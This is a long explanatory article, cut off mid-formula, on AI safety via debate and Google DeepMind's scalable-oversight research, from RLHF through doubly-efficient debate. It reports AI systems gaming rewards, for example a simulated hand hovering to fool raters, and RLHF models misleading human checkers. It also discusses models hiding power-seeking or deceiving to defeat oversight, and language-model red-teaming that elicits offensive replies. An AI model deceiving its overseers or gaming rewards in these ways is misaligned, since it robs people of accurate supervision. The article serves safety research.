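# From AI safety via debate to amplified oversight in Google DeepMind's research

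## How AI debate is meant to help a weaker judge

AI debate is a way of training AI systems in which two of them argue about the answer to a question and a less capable judge, ultimately a human, decides who wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while all three worked at the AI company OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving later continued the work at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Developers train AI systems by rewarding output that people approve of, but people sometimes approve of things that are wrong. The proposal responds to this weakness.

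The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, derived that reward from people's choices. Raters watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learned to predict their picks. If it gave the two clips total rewards r₁ and r₂, its predicted probability that a rater would prefer the first was e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂). The system in training then learned to maximise the predicted reward. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip without anyone having to define a good one.

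This procedure rewards approval. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use that term for behaviour that satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving the outcome its designer wanted. In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block upside down instead of stacking it. Reward hacking, a closely related term, means gaining high reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task well. These problems can also occur with human raters. In the 2017 experiments, a simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to the rater to be grasping the object. A second camera would have exposed the trick, but somebody rating a long piece of reasoning in an unfamiliar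 field has no comparable check.

Researchers disagree about how much ordinary RLHF teaches language models to mislead people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to check a model's answers to questions about a long text. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41.0% before RLHF to 65.1% after it, although the model had barely become more accurate. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported bugs in the code that may account for much of the effect. The reward model scored arguments without seeing the text, and the model in training saw texts cut too short to answer about 86 to 88% of the questions, so it could learn little besides persuasion. They fixed both bugs in one experiment (not the one behind the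 figures above), switched to a newer model, and found that RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the part with human raters. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and the case for debate rests more on that incentive than on any measured effect.

The incentive matters more as AI systems take on work that their supervisors cannot check. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to keep supervision accurate when AI systems become more capable than their supervisors. *The Oversight Game* (2025) traces the problem to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues. Many of the proposed methods use AI systems to help with supervision, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) counts debate among the main ones.

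### The game

In the simplest version, which Irving and colleagues describe for question answering, the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which debater won.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, and each debater learns to win more often.

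The paper suggests giving the judge an instruction like "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Each debater picks the answer it expects to be able to defend, rather than being assigned a side, and the hope is that this will be the true one. The reward in the last step is deliberately zero-sum. If both debaters could be rewarded for seeming honest, they could do well by telling the judge the same lie, and neither would have a reason to expose it.

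The system trains by self-play, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did to learn Go. It debates a copy of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. Having people judge every debate would cost too much, so a reward model trained on a sample of human verdicts could judge most debates. After training, the developer can skip the debate and take the answer from step 2.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after any of these statements might have chosen wrongly, so the debate continues until one side has nothing to add that could change the judge's mind. In a conversation between friends, Alice could reasonably switch to Hawaii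 halfway through, but in the debate she would lose, because she would be conceding that she could not defend Alaska against Bali.

### Why one line of argument can be enough

The ban on switching keeps debates short. If every statement has ten sensible replies, six statements allow a million different debates. The real reason for the right answer may lie in that whole tree of points and counterpoints, but the judge sees only one path through it. That path is informative because each debater took the branch most favourable to its own side at each of its turns, so if Alice loses, she has lost with the best case she could find. Similarly, an amateur at Go can learn from a single game between two professionals. The amateur could not have found the moves, or even graded them, but can count the score at the end. The inference depends on the players' skill, so a game between two beginners is weak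 evidence about whether the opening was sound.

Debate might help a judge check long contracts. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, and that no developer can pay experts to read an entire contract for each piece of training feedback. A judge might have to decide whether a 4,000-page supply contract ever obliges the buyer to pay for goods the buyer has rejected. Alice says no. Bob says yes and cites a clause on page 2,918 under which the buyer pays for "all goods delivered". Alice replies that a definition on page 14 limits "delivered" to goods the buyer has accepted. Bob answers that the definition applies only to Part One, as its first line states, and that page 2,918 is in Part Six. If Alice has no reply, the judge can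 settle the question by reading three short passages.

If the contract had been sound, Bob would have had to name some page, and the judge could have looked at it. But no single passage can prove Alice's "no". The only evidence for it is that a capable opponent, with every reason to find a bad clause, failed to produce one. The example also depends on quotations that neither side can fake and on a fault in one place. If the fault lay in the combined effect of two hundred harmless-looking clauses, Bob would have to summarize them and defend whichever part of the summary Alice attacked. Irving and colleagues think this works when the pieces simply add up and are unsure about other cases.

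Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computing resources they require, gives the idea an exact form. Replace the human judge with a program H that has to be quick: its running time may grow as a polynomial in the length of the question (n² or n³, say, but not 2ⁿ). Working alone, H can answer the questions in the class called P. If an AI system may hand H a piece of evidence x to check, H can also deal with NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once somebody has found them, as with a completed sudoku. Irving and colleagues compare this to ordinary reinforcement learning, where the human need only recognise a good result. Now let an opponent answer with y. Alice wins on question q if there is some x such that H accepts whatever y Bob chooses, or in symbols:

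∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Each statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the front of the formula. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play solves every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. The proof is two lines long because textbooks already characterise PSPACE by alternating formulas of this kind.

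For example, suppose Alice gives a count of the primes below 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) and a count for each half of that range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half again, and so on. After forty rounds, one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has done some additions and subtractions and one primality test, instead of checking about a trillion numbers.

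*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how little of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose a computation has a million elementary logical steps. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob names one that he says is wrong, which takes 20 bits. The judge reads those bits, the claimed result of that step and its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits. More generally, the paper proves that any question debate can decide efficiently can be decided by a debate in which the judge reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. Judging whether a sentence is misleading is much messier for a human than checking one logical step, and in *AI safety via debate*, Irving and colleagues offered the comparison with PSPACE as an analogy and did not expect trained systems to reach all of it.

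### The experiment with digits

In 2018 language models were too weak to debate in prose, so the first test used pictures. The judge was a small image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from only four or six of its bright pixels. The debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels, which they could select but not alter. The debaters' extra information stood in for an ability to reason better than the judge, and later experiments kept this substitution.

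| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar names a digit in advance | Debate, liar may change digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |

The debate columns give the share of games that the honest player won. The last column compares more directly with the judge alone, because the judge still chooses among all ten digits and any wrong guess counts as a win for the liar. When the liar has to commit in advance, the judge compares only two digits, which is easier. This is partly offset because the researchers played out all nine possible lies for each image and gave the liar the win if any succeeded. Much of the extra gain probably comes from the honest player knowing which lie to refute. If the liar has declared a 6, the honest player can reveal pixels where a 6 has no ink.

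Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because players could show only bright pixels, so an honest player could not point to an empty spot where an 8 would have had a stroke. This seemingly harmless restriction on evidence probably favoured particular lies. The debaters were also not trained. They chose their moves with a search program that simulated 10,000 continuations per move and could consult the judge freely. The result therefore applies to games in which both sides play very well, and it does not show whether training would produce such players.

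The team built a website where two human debaters argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the web post that accompanied the paper, reports that the honest side tended to win these informal games, even though the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information to give the liar a chance. The team had not yet run a formal trial.

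### What has to be true for it to work

Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and not others. One reason to believe it is that a lie has to fit all the facts around it, while an opponent needs to find only one that it doesn't fit. But the refutation also has to persuade the judge. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and a true rebuttal may rest on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not. The claim also presumes well-matched debaters, because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Irving soon came to think that keeping the judge silent was a mistake. In 2022 he told Daniel Filan, in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, that the human has to be able to ask questions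 and say what they currently believe, so that the debaters can clear up misunderstandings before the verdict.

The PSPACE theorem does not settle this, because it assumes a judge who never errs and debaters who are already perfect, whereas in practice the debaters have to be trained. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) modelled that training, with debaters who must learn from verdicts what the judge accepts. They constructed cases in which opposed debaters can never learn the right answers, while cooperating ones learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. They also showed that, for any constant d above 1, there are problems on which the best deterministic learner makes d mistakes under a perfect judge, but on the order of d times k mistakes when the judge gets k rounds wrong. In more familiar kinds of online learning, the learner's error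 rate can fall to roughly the rate of bad feedback, but in debate it may never fall that far.

The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting game, an honest Alice must know the correct count before she makes her first claim, and in the general case an honest debater may need exponentially many steps to prepare. No real system has that much computing power, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras redesigned the game in 2023 for honest debaters with limited resources. Limited debaters are also vulnerable to obfuscated arguments, which are long chains of steps with a flaw that neither side can feasibly locate.

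## The 2022 plan: debate within DeepMind's bet on scalable oversight

DeepMind's alignment researchers explained what they wanted from debate in two informal documents, a job advertisement and a set of slides. Rohin Shah and Geoffrey Irving posted the advertisement on 13 May 2022. Victoria Krakovna and Shah posted the slides on 7 March 2023, after a talk at a seminar for people entering the field. Krakovna, who posts online as Vika, collected both in the series *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022), which is dated 25 November 2022 but had the slides added later. Much of the work the two documents describe was already under way in 2022.

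Neither document was binding on DeepMind. Krakovna and Shah wrote that the slides gave the alignment team's views, that DeepMind had not officially endorsed them, and that the plan was unfinished. They also dropped the original title, which had called the slides the team's strategy, because some readers thought the slides covered all of the team's views on the subject.

### Two teams and a three-part plan

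In 2022 DeepMind's technical safety group for artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with roughly human abilities across most intellectual work) had two relevant subteams. Shah led the Alignment Team, which looked for new approaches, ran many small projects at once and relied mostly on abstract argument to judge whether an idea would scale. Irving led the Scalable Alignment Team, which took a few promising ideas and tried them on the strongest language models available. Irving's team handled the work on debate. Two years later, *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) described a single AGI Safety & Alignment team with scalable oversight as one of its subteams. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) refers readers to a 2025 paper for the current strategy.

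Irving's team started from three ways in which training on human judgements can go wrong. Raters may miss errors or reason badly. The model's real reasons may stay hidden even when its answer looks good. And a model that reasons well in training may still fail in a new situation. The plan had a part for each:

1. Help the raters. Models should explain themselves, cite evidence and argue against themselves when they are wrong.
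2. Make the explanations match the model's actual reasoning, for example with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network.
3. Search deliberately for inputs that make the model fail, which researchers call red-teaming.

Shah and Irving gave debate as the example of the first part, but they did not think any part would be enough by itself. A model that only has to help raters could decide first and invent a justification afterwards, so even a debate that reliably picked the better argument would not show whether that argument was the model's real reason for its answer. A complete and truthful record of the model's reasoning might run to terabytes, which nobody could read. The first two parts together would still miss rare failures, and red-teaming needs both of them to establish what counts as a failure.

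They interpreted debate broadly, writing that the right way to read the idea was that "agents should critique themselves", which many different protocols could satisfy. They wanted a protocol that could incorporate better interpretability tools as they were developed and give outside overseers some leverage over the system. They also mentioned cross-examination, which means questioning a separate copy of a debater that has not seen the debate so far, to expose inconsistent claims. This would build some red-teaming into the debate.

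### Irving's route to debate

In July 2022, Filan asked Irving what had become of debate, and Irving replied that he was still working towards it. His team had built parts of it but had not yet reached long debates with several rounds. Most of the main uncertainties remained, including whether debate would work at all. Irving was "pretty confident" that future models would critique themselves, but less confident about the rest, such as which protocol to use.

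Irving pictured an argument as a tree whose branches end in facts that the judge can check. If those facts have to be common knowledge, debate can handle few interesting questions, so he wanted debaters to be able to bring in outside evidence. He had earlier worked on summarization because the article seemed to supply everything a rater needed. But good summaries turned out to use information from outside the article, for example to explain jargon or convert currencies. This persuaded him to work with open questions and let the model look things up.

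Irving expected the exchanges he now wanted between debaters and judge to emerge largely from training, because a debater gains by finding out what the judge thinks before the verdict. Filan objected that the judge's time is expensive and that debaters who know the judge well may be better at manipulation. Irving thought the benefits clearly outweighed these drawbacks. He said he would not feel very safe if a strong, malicious debater was harmless only because it understood people poorly. The rules should make honesty the winning strategy even against a debater who knows the judge well. Nobody had yet shown that debate could meet this demanding standard.

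Irving also said he was working on only half of the problem. The other half, which he left to others, is to get models to make a sincere attempt at explaining themselves, instead of ignoring the game and deceiving everybody. He mostly assumed that this could be done, and worked on a game that gets as much as possible out of a small amount of fallible human judgement. A method that lets weak human feedback steer a powerful model also makes the model more capable, so his work could bring AGI closer. He accepted this risk because he did not think the half he left to others could solve the problem alone.

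### Evidence a judge can check

The contract debate described earlier depended on quotations that neither side could fake. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduced GopherCite, a system that could supply them. GopherCite was a version of Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training). It passed a question to Google Search, read the resulting pages, and wrote an answer followed by a supporting quote. As GopherCite wrote the quote, the software allowed only text that appeared word for word in the source.

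Raters decided whether each answer was plausible and whether the quote was enough to establish it. A reward model trained on about 33,000 rated pairs of answers learned to imitate the raters' judgments, and GopherCite used it to pick the best of many candidate answers. Raters found the best version's answers both plausible and supported on 80% of 115 factual questions and 67% of 121 questions that asked for an explanation. When the system declined the roughly 30% of questions where its answers scored lowest with the reward model, these figures rose to about 90% and 80%.

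A genuine quote can still support a false answer. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit false answers from language models, raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Part of the problem is that few web pages explicitly deny that Red Bull gives people wings, so GopherCite can find little to quote in support of the true answer.

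Menick and colleagues suggested debate as a remedy for some of these failures. If one side cited a striking study, an opponent could cite later studies that failed to replicate it. An opponent would also help with negative claims, as in the contract debate. A judge could accept that no US president was ever an AI researcher if the opponent failed to name one. Menick and colleagues thought statistical claims would need something stronger, since a single example cannot establish what share of Wikipedia's plant articles contain the word "foam". They only proposed using debate, and GopherCite itself had no opponent and gave one quote per answer.

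### An opponent that looks for mistakes

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one copy of Gopher as something closer to an opponent. It wrote questions, a chatbot made from the same model answered them, and a classifier flagged offensive replies. Given little more than an instruction to list questions to ask someone, the first copy produced half a million. About 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply, which gave the researchers more than 18,000 failures to study. Irving told Filan that the classifier did not need to be very accurate as long as it missed few real failures, because people could weed out the false alarms.

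The team then used reinforcement learning to reward the questioner whenever the chatbot gave an offensive reply. The most aggressive version succeeded more than 40% of the time, but it mostly repeated one kind of question, with 78% of its questions containing the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

Irving described this as a very primitive first example of the self-play in debate. Only the attacker learned, and Perez and colleagues left training it together with the chatbot for later. A chatbot that learned from each attack would probably have stopped failing on the question about invisibility, and the attacker would have had to find another way to make it fail. But self-play would not correct the classifier. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless kind of reply, the attacker will learn to elicit it and the chatbot will learn to avoid it. In a debate, the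 judge's mistakes would cause the corresponding problem.

### Knowing when to ask a person

Gleave and Irving (2022) calculated in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that one person would need more than four years of full-time work to make 100,000 comparisons at five minutes each. A reward model would therefore have to judge most debates, and it would be useful to know which ones to send to a human.

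This requires separating two kinds of uncertainty. Before someone flips a coin, no practical information will improve on a 50% forecast. Once the coin has landed under someone's hand, the forecast is still 50%, but looking would reveal the answer. Human labels are useful for this second kind. If two raters would disagree about a summary only because their tastes differ, asking another rater teaches the model little.

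Gleave and Irving tried to detect the second kind by training several reward models and measuring how much they disagreed. Each model started from the same language model but had its own random final layer and its own sample of the data. The researchers used the disagreement to choose 4,096 comparisons between summaries for labelling, from a pool of about 93,000. The resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on comparisons picked at random. In a separate test where the researchers knew the true probability of each label, the correlation between estimated uncertainty and actual error was at most 0.36.

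Gleave and Irving suspected that reward models with a common origin were too similar for their disagreement to be useful. Irving told Filan that he still thought the problem was solvable, although he could not fully explain the failure. GopherCite's successful refusals do not contradict this result, because a system deciding whether to answer needs only a rough estimate of how good its answer is, and whether more data would help does not matter to that decision.

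### Sparrow and supervision by dialogue

In September 2022, two months after Irving's interview, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) introduced Sparrow, a chatbot made from the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Sparrow had 23 rules to follow, such as not offering financial advice, and raters tried to make it break one rule at a time. They succeeded in 8% of conversations. When Sparrow cited evidence from a web search to answer a factual question, the evidence supported its answer 78% of the time.

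Sparrow did not debate, but Glaese and colleagues chose dialogue as its task partly to gain experience and build software for later work in which people would supervise models by talking to them. To show why this would be needed, they gave an example in which researchers who had helped build Sparrow took several turns of discussion to assess its short conversation with a user looking for a boyfriend. One researcher objected that Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman. A colleague pointed out that it had assumed only that the user wanted a boyfriend, and the first researcher agreed that the reply was good. Then someone else noticed that Sparrow had said it was "clearly not a male", which did not make clear that it had no gender.

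Glaese and colleagues thought that capable models could eventually supply such corrections, and they described debate as the adversarial form of this kind of dialogue. But the discussion in their example improved when the researcher conceded a point, whereas a debater who concedes loses. They wanted some mix of competition and cooperation but did not yet know what it should be. They also considered the early evidence mixed. Criticisms written by a model had helped people find flaws in summaries in one study, but in another, showing people explanations had not made their answers more accurate.

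### Debate's place in the slides

Krakovna and Shah expected the greatest danger to come from a model that learns to seek power and hides this from its developers. They divided the work on preventing this into components, which make a model aligned, and enablers, which help people notice when it isn't. They put "Scalable oversight (Sparrow, debate)" under outer alignment, the problem of rewarding the behaviour people want, and red-teaming under inner alignment, the problem of getting the model to learn the intended goal from those rewards. They listed cross-examination among the enablers, as a way to detect misaligned reasoning.

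They named scalable oversight as one of DeepMind's three "particularly big bets", along with mechanistic interpretability (working out the computations inside a network) and capability evaluations (tests of what a model can do). Debate was one of their two examples of scalable oversight, but it was not among the current projects they listed for Irving's team. Those were Sparrow, red-teaming and process-based feedback, which rewards the steps a model takes as well as the result. The list was only an outline, so it may have left out some work on debate. But debate's absence fits Irving's account of a team that was still assembling the parts.

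The slides compared this plan with OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), published that August. *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023) introduced Leike as a researcher who had spent four years on human feedback and related methods at DeepMind before moving to OpenAI in early 2021. Both plans extended human feedback by using AI to help people give it. OpenAI wanted to use these methods to build an AI system aligned well enough to help solve the remaining alignment problems. Krakovna and Shah gave automated research a smaller role and mostly expected other groups to produce the tools for it. They were also less confident that components such as scalable oversight would work by default, and relied more on interpretability and capability tests to reveal when those components had failed.

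The researchers' firm commitments were fairly modest. They would keep building towards debate and its variants, and they were hiring machine-learning researchers, engineers and cognitive scientists to do it. They set no date for a working debate system and named no result that would make them give up the idea. Their optimism rested on several hopes, mainly that the worst outcomes would occur when an AI system knows it is doing something people don't want. They also hoped that oversight would not have to withstand a misaligned superintelligence, because it would steer training away from producing one early enough. Developers can restart training, choose the data and inspect the model during it. If models learned to use deception to defeat the oversight methods, Krakovna and Shah hoped to catch some of them doing so and show the evidence to the people making decisions about AI.

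## Doubly-efficient debate, 2023

In November 2023, Brown-Cohen and two colleagues at Google DeepMind published a theory of debate that no longer requires honest debaters to have unlimited computing power or the judge to always answer the same question the same way. An honest debater can beat an opponent with unlimited computing power while doing little more work than it would take to solve the problem alone. The number of human judgements need not grow with the length of the task. They called this doubly-efficient debate, after earlier work on doubly-efficient proofs, in which a calculation is delegated to a powerful but untrusted computer and a weaker one checks the result with little computation.

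*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the paper and possible extensions, uses the example of Robert Moses to show why such checks are needed. Moses held no elected office, but he drafted laws for New York State and gained enormous power from a few key phrases whose effect the legislators did not notice. A language model that drafts laws could gain power in the same way. An equally skilled opponent would search for those phrases, as Bob searched the supply contract for a bad clause.

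### The model

A task in this theory is a list of instructions, M, that takes T steps to carry out and ends in yes or no. Most steps are routine, but some call for human judgement, such as deciding whether a study has a clear flaw. The theory represents human judgement by an oracle that answers a yes-or-no question in one step. The oracle is a black box, meaning that anyone can question it but nobody can use a description of how it works. It can also stand for other outside information, such as search results or sensor readings.

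Alice argues that the answer is yes, and Bob argues that it is no. Both debaters and the judge, which the paper calls the verifier, can consult the oracle. A debater does this by predicting what a person would say, using what the model learned in training, but when the judge consults the oracle, the developer has to ask real people. The amount of human input a debate needs therefore depends only on how many questions the judge asks the oracle.

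A debate protocol has to satisfy two conditions, with c above one half and s below it:

- Completeness: if the right answer is yes, an honest Alice gets the judge to accept with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
- Soundness: if the right answer is no, an honest Bob keeps that probability down to at most s, whatever Alice does.

The dishonest debater may use strategies that take unlimited computing power, but the honest debater must finish in polynomial time. For the protocol to be doubly efficient, the judge must also be fast, with a running time that grows at most linearly with the length of the question and of a single oracle query. The number of queries the judge makes must grow more slowly than the length of the question, and ideally not at all. These requirements make precise the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

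The paper's results guarantee that a winning honest strategy exists and that a model could run it with a feasible amount of computation, but not that self-play will find it. Irving and colleagues had suggested in 2018 that, after training, a developer could skip the debate and just take the answer. In this paper, the developer keeps running the debate, without human judges, and trusts Alice's output unless Bob, her opponent, objects.

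### Why one prover is not enough

Complexity theorists already had ways for a weak verifier to check a powerful machine, most of which need no opponent. In an interactive proof, a single untrusted prover answers the verifier's questions. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that such proofs can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class that debate covers in the 2018 theory. The PCP theorem shows that a prover can write out the solution to a problem so that reading three random bits of it is a meaningful check.

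Neither result holds in general once the computation includes a black box. The proofs translate a computation into algebra and test the resulting equations at random points, which requires the exact rules of the computation, and nobody has such rules for human judgement. A result relativises if it still holds when everyone has access to the same oracle, and researchers showed in the 1990s that these two do not. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves a related limit. No proof system with short proofs that are quick to check can cover all computations that query a random oracle, even if the prover and verifier can interact and the system only has to stop cheaters with limited computing power.

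Suppose a task collects a thousand human judgements and outputs whether the number of yeses is odd. A lying prover can change the result by misreporting one judgement. If the verifier asks people about ten judgements picked at random, it has a 1% chance of finding the false one. To be reasonably sure of finding it, the verifier would have to check nearly all of them.

If Bob, the opponent, can predict the thousand answers, he will know which one is false. He names it, the judge asks the oracle about it, and Alice loses. The judge doesn't have to trust Bob, because the check will also show if he has named a correct answer. The argument doesn't depend on how the oracle works, so it also holds when the oracle is a person.

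### Halving the computation

The simplest protocol in the paper assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. Alice claims that the instructions lead from the starting point to a yes in T steps. She states what the computer's entire memory would contain halfway through. If her final answer is wrong, at least one half of the computation must contain an error. Bob says which half is wrong, Alice states the memory contents halfway through that half, and they repeat this until one step is left. This is the same repeated halving as in the prime-counting game, applied to an arbitrary computation.

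For example, a model might read the 1,024 clauses of a contract in order while keeping a list of the buyer's obligations. Alice first shows the list as it supposedly stood after clause 512. After ten rounds, the judge has one clause and the lists from before and after it, and decides whether the clause justifies the change.

Alice carries out the instructions only once. Bob has to rerun the disputed stretch in each round, but the stretch halves every time, so his total work is also proportional to T, apart from a logarithmic factor for bookkeeping. The judge asks people at most one question but also has to read every snapshot of the memory, which takes time proportional to S log T for a memory of size S. If the memory holds a list of obligations hundreds of pages long, even ten snapshots would be a burden to read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the best comparable protocol with one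 prover takes time proportional to S², again up to logarithmic factors, and does not work with a black box because it relies on the PCP theorem.

### Cross-examination

Cross-examination removes the need to read those snapshots. The idea predates the paper. In *Writeup*, their 2020 report on debate research, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues credit a conversation with Chelsea Voss as the inspiration. Cross-examination works against a liar that adapts its story to each challenge, because a fresh copy has no record of which story it is supposed to support. A developer can easily get a fresh copy of a language model by querying it again with the earlier messages removed.

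The 2023 definition also lets the judge read only selected parts of the debate. This allows the same short protocol as in the earlier example with a million logical steps, except that a step may now require human judgement. Alice writes out the result of every step, Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step, asking people at most one question.

If Alice has made no mistake, Bob has no wrong step to name. If her final answer is wrong, at least one step must not follow from the earlier results it depends on, and Bob can find it by doing the computation himself. The judge's time depends on the length of one question and on the logarithm of T, which is roughly the number of digits needed to give the disputed step's position. It no longer depends on the size of the memory.

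The saving in this protocol comes entirely from selective reading, and it uses no separate copies. The protocol also covers tasks in which Alice has to find a solution herself. She first proposes a solution, which complexity theorists call a witness, then writes out an argument that it works, and Bob attacks a step of that argument. The paper's time limit applies when an honest Alice already has a correct witness, so it excludes the work of finding one. If Bob wins, the judge learns that this solution fails, but a better one may still exist.

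### When people disagree

People often give different answers to the same question, so the paper's main theorem uses an oracle that answers at random. The probability that it answers yes to a question corresponds to the share of raters who would say yes. The instructions therefore also lead to a yes with some probability, which Alice claims is at least two thirds. The theory assumes that if she is wrong, the probability is at most one third.

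Randomness makes small lies more dangerous. Alice could misstate each of a million probabilities by an amount too small for anyone to detect, and the errors could add up to a completely different result. The paper excludes tasks that are too sensitive to such errors by requiring M to be K-Lipschitz. This means that if someone replaces the oracle O with another oracle O′, and no question's probability of a yes changes by more than δ, then the probability of the final yes changes by less than K times δ:

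|P[M with O says yes] − P[M with O′ says yes]| < K · δ

For example, suppose the instructions are to ask a thousand raters one question and follow the majority, and two thirds of people would say yes. The outcome hardly changes until the share of yeses falls by about a sixth, to near one half, so K is about 5. Now suppose the instructions are instead to ask a thousand different questions on which nearly everyone agrees, and output whether the number of yeses is odd. Changing every probability by one in a million changes the final probability by about one in a thousand, so K is about 1,000. The number of human judgements the judge needs grows with K², so the protocol saves effort only if K is small compared with the square root of T.

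The protocol goes through the computation one step at a time. At each step:

1. Alice states the probability that the next result is a yes.
2. Alice asks a separate copy of Bob for a random number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a separate copy of Alice for another. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part.
3. If the sum is no greater than Alice's stated probability, the result is a yes. Otherwise it is a no.
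4. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks Alice stated the wrong probability.

Without the second step, Alice could truthfully state a probability of three quarters and then choose whichever result suited her. If the two copies answer 0.83 and 0.41, the sum is 1.24, which becomes 0.24, and the result is a yes. The sum is completely random as long as one of the two numbers is, so an honest debater can keep the draw fair without the other's cooperation. The separate copies matter because a copy that knew the other number could choose its own to fix the result.

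If Bob never stops the debate, the judge accepts the result of the last step. If he does, the judge asks many people the disputed question and compares the share who answer yes with Alice's figure. Alice loses if the two are too far apart and wins if they are close, so Bob loses if his objection is groundless.

The margins for error depend on a number d, which the paper sets to 150K. An honest Alice estimates each probability to within 1/(8d), the judge rules against her if the measured gap is at least 1/(4d), and an honest Bob objects only if his estimate differs from hers by at least 1/(2d). Bob is more tolerant than the judge because both estimates contain error, and he should object only when the judge is very likely to agree.

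Alice can still misstate her figures by amounts too small for Bob to challenge. But the debate then proceeds as if she had followed the same instructions with a slightly different population of raters, whose probabilities all lie within 1/d of the real ones. By the Lipschitz condition, this changes the final probability by at most K/d, which is 1/150. After allowing for unlucky samples, the honest side wins with probability at least 60%. Repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority verdict would raise this to 99%.

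The table gives the order of growth for each protocol, where l is the length of one question to the oracle.

| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions to people | Honest side wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | T log T | S log T | At most 1 | Always |
| One disputed step | T log T | l log T | At most 1 | Always |
| Random answers | K² T log T | K² + l log T | K² | At least 60% |

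### A debate about caffeine

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the protocol with a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher writes a plan for a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier studies. The plan is to search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws, and keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks. The last steps are to combine the remaining studies in a statistical model and investigate why their results differ.

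The plan is M, and the oracle determines whether a flaw is clear. Alice carries out the plan and records everything relevant to each decision, including the passages that led her to exclude a study. Bob checks her work. Suppose Alice excludes a study and estimates a 3/4 probability that a person would find a clear flaw in it. Bob objects, and the judge puts the question to human raters. Alice wins if close to three quarters of them find a clear flaw, and Bob wins otherwise.

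The raters are therefore testing Alice's forecast of human opinion. With the paper's margins and K equal to 1, she would lose if 74% of them agreed with her, because the measured share must be within 1/600 of her 75% figure, or between about 74.8% and 75.2%. If Bob had not challenged her figure, the random draw would have excluded the study three times out of four. A meta-analysis whose conclusion depended on many such borderline studies could have a large K, and the guarantee would then require many more human judgments.

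The researcher can also leave the planning to Alice, who then has to propose a method, justify each part and carry it out. Bob can object to both the justification and the execution.

### A constant of 20 million

If K does not grow with the length of the task, neither does the number of human judgements, and in this sense the paper describes it as constant. For a disputed step, the judge needs r samples, where

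r = 192 · d² · log 100

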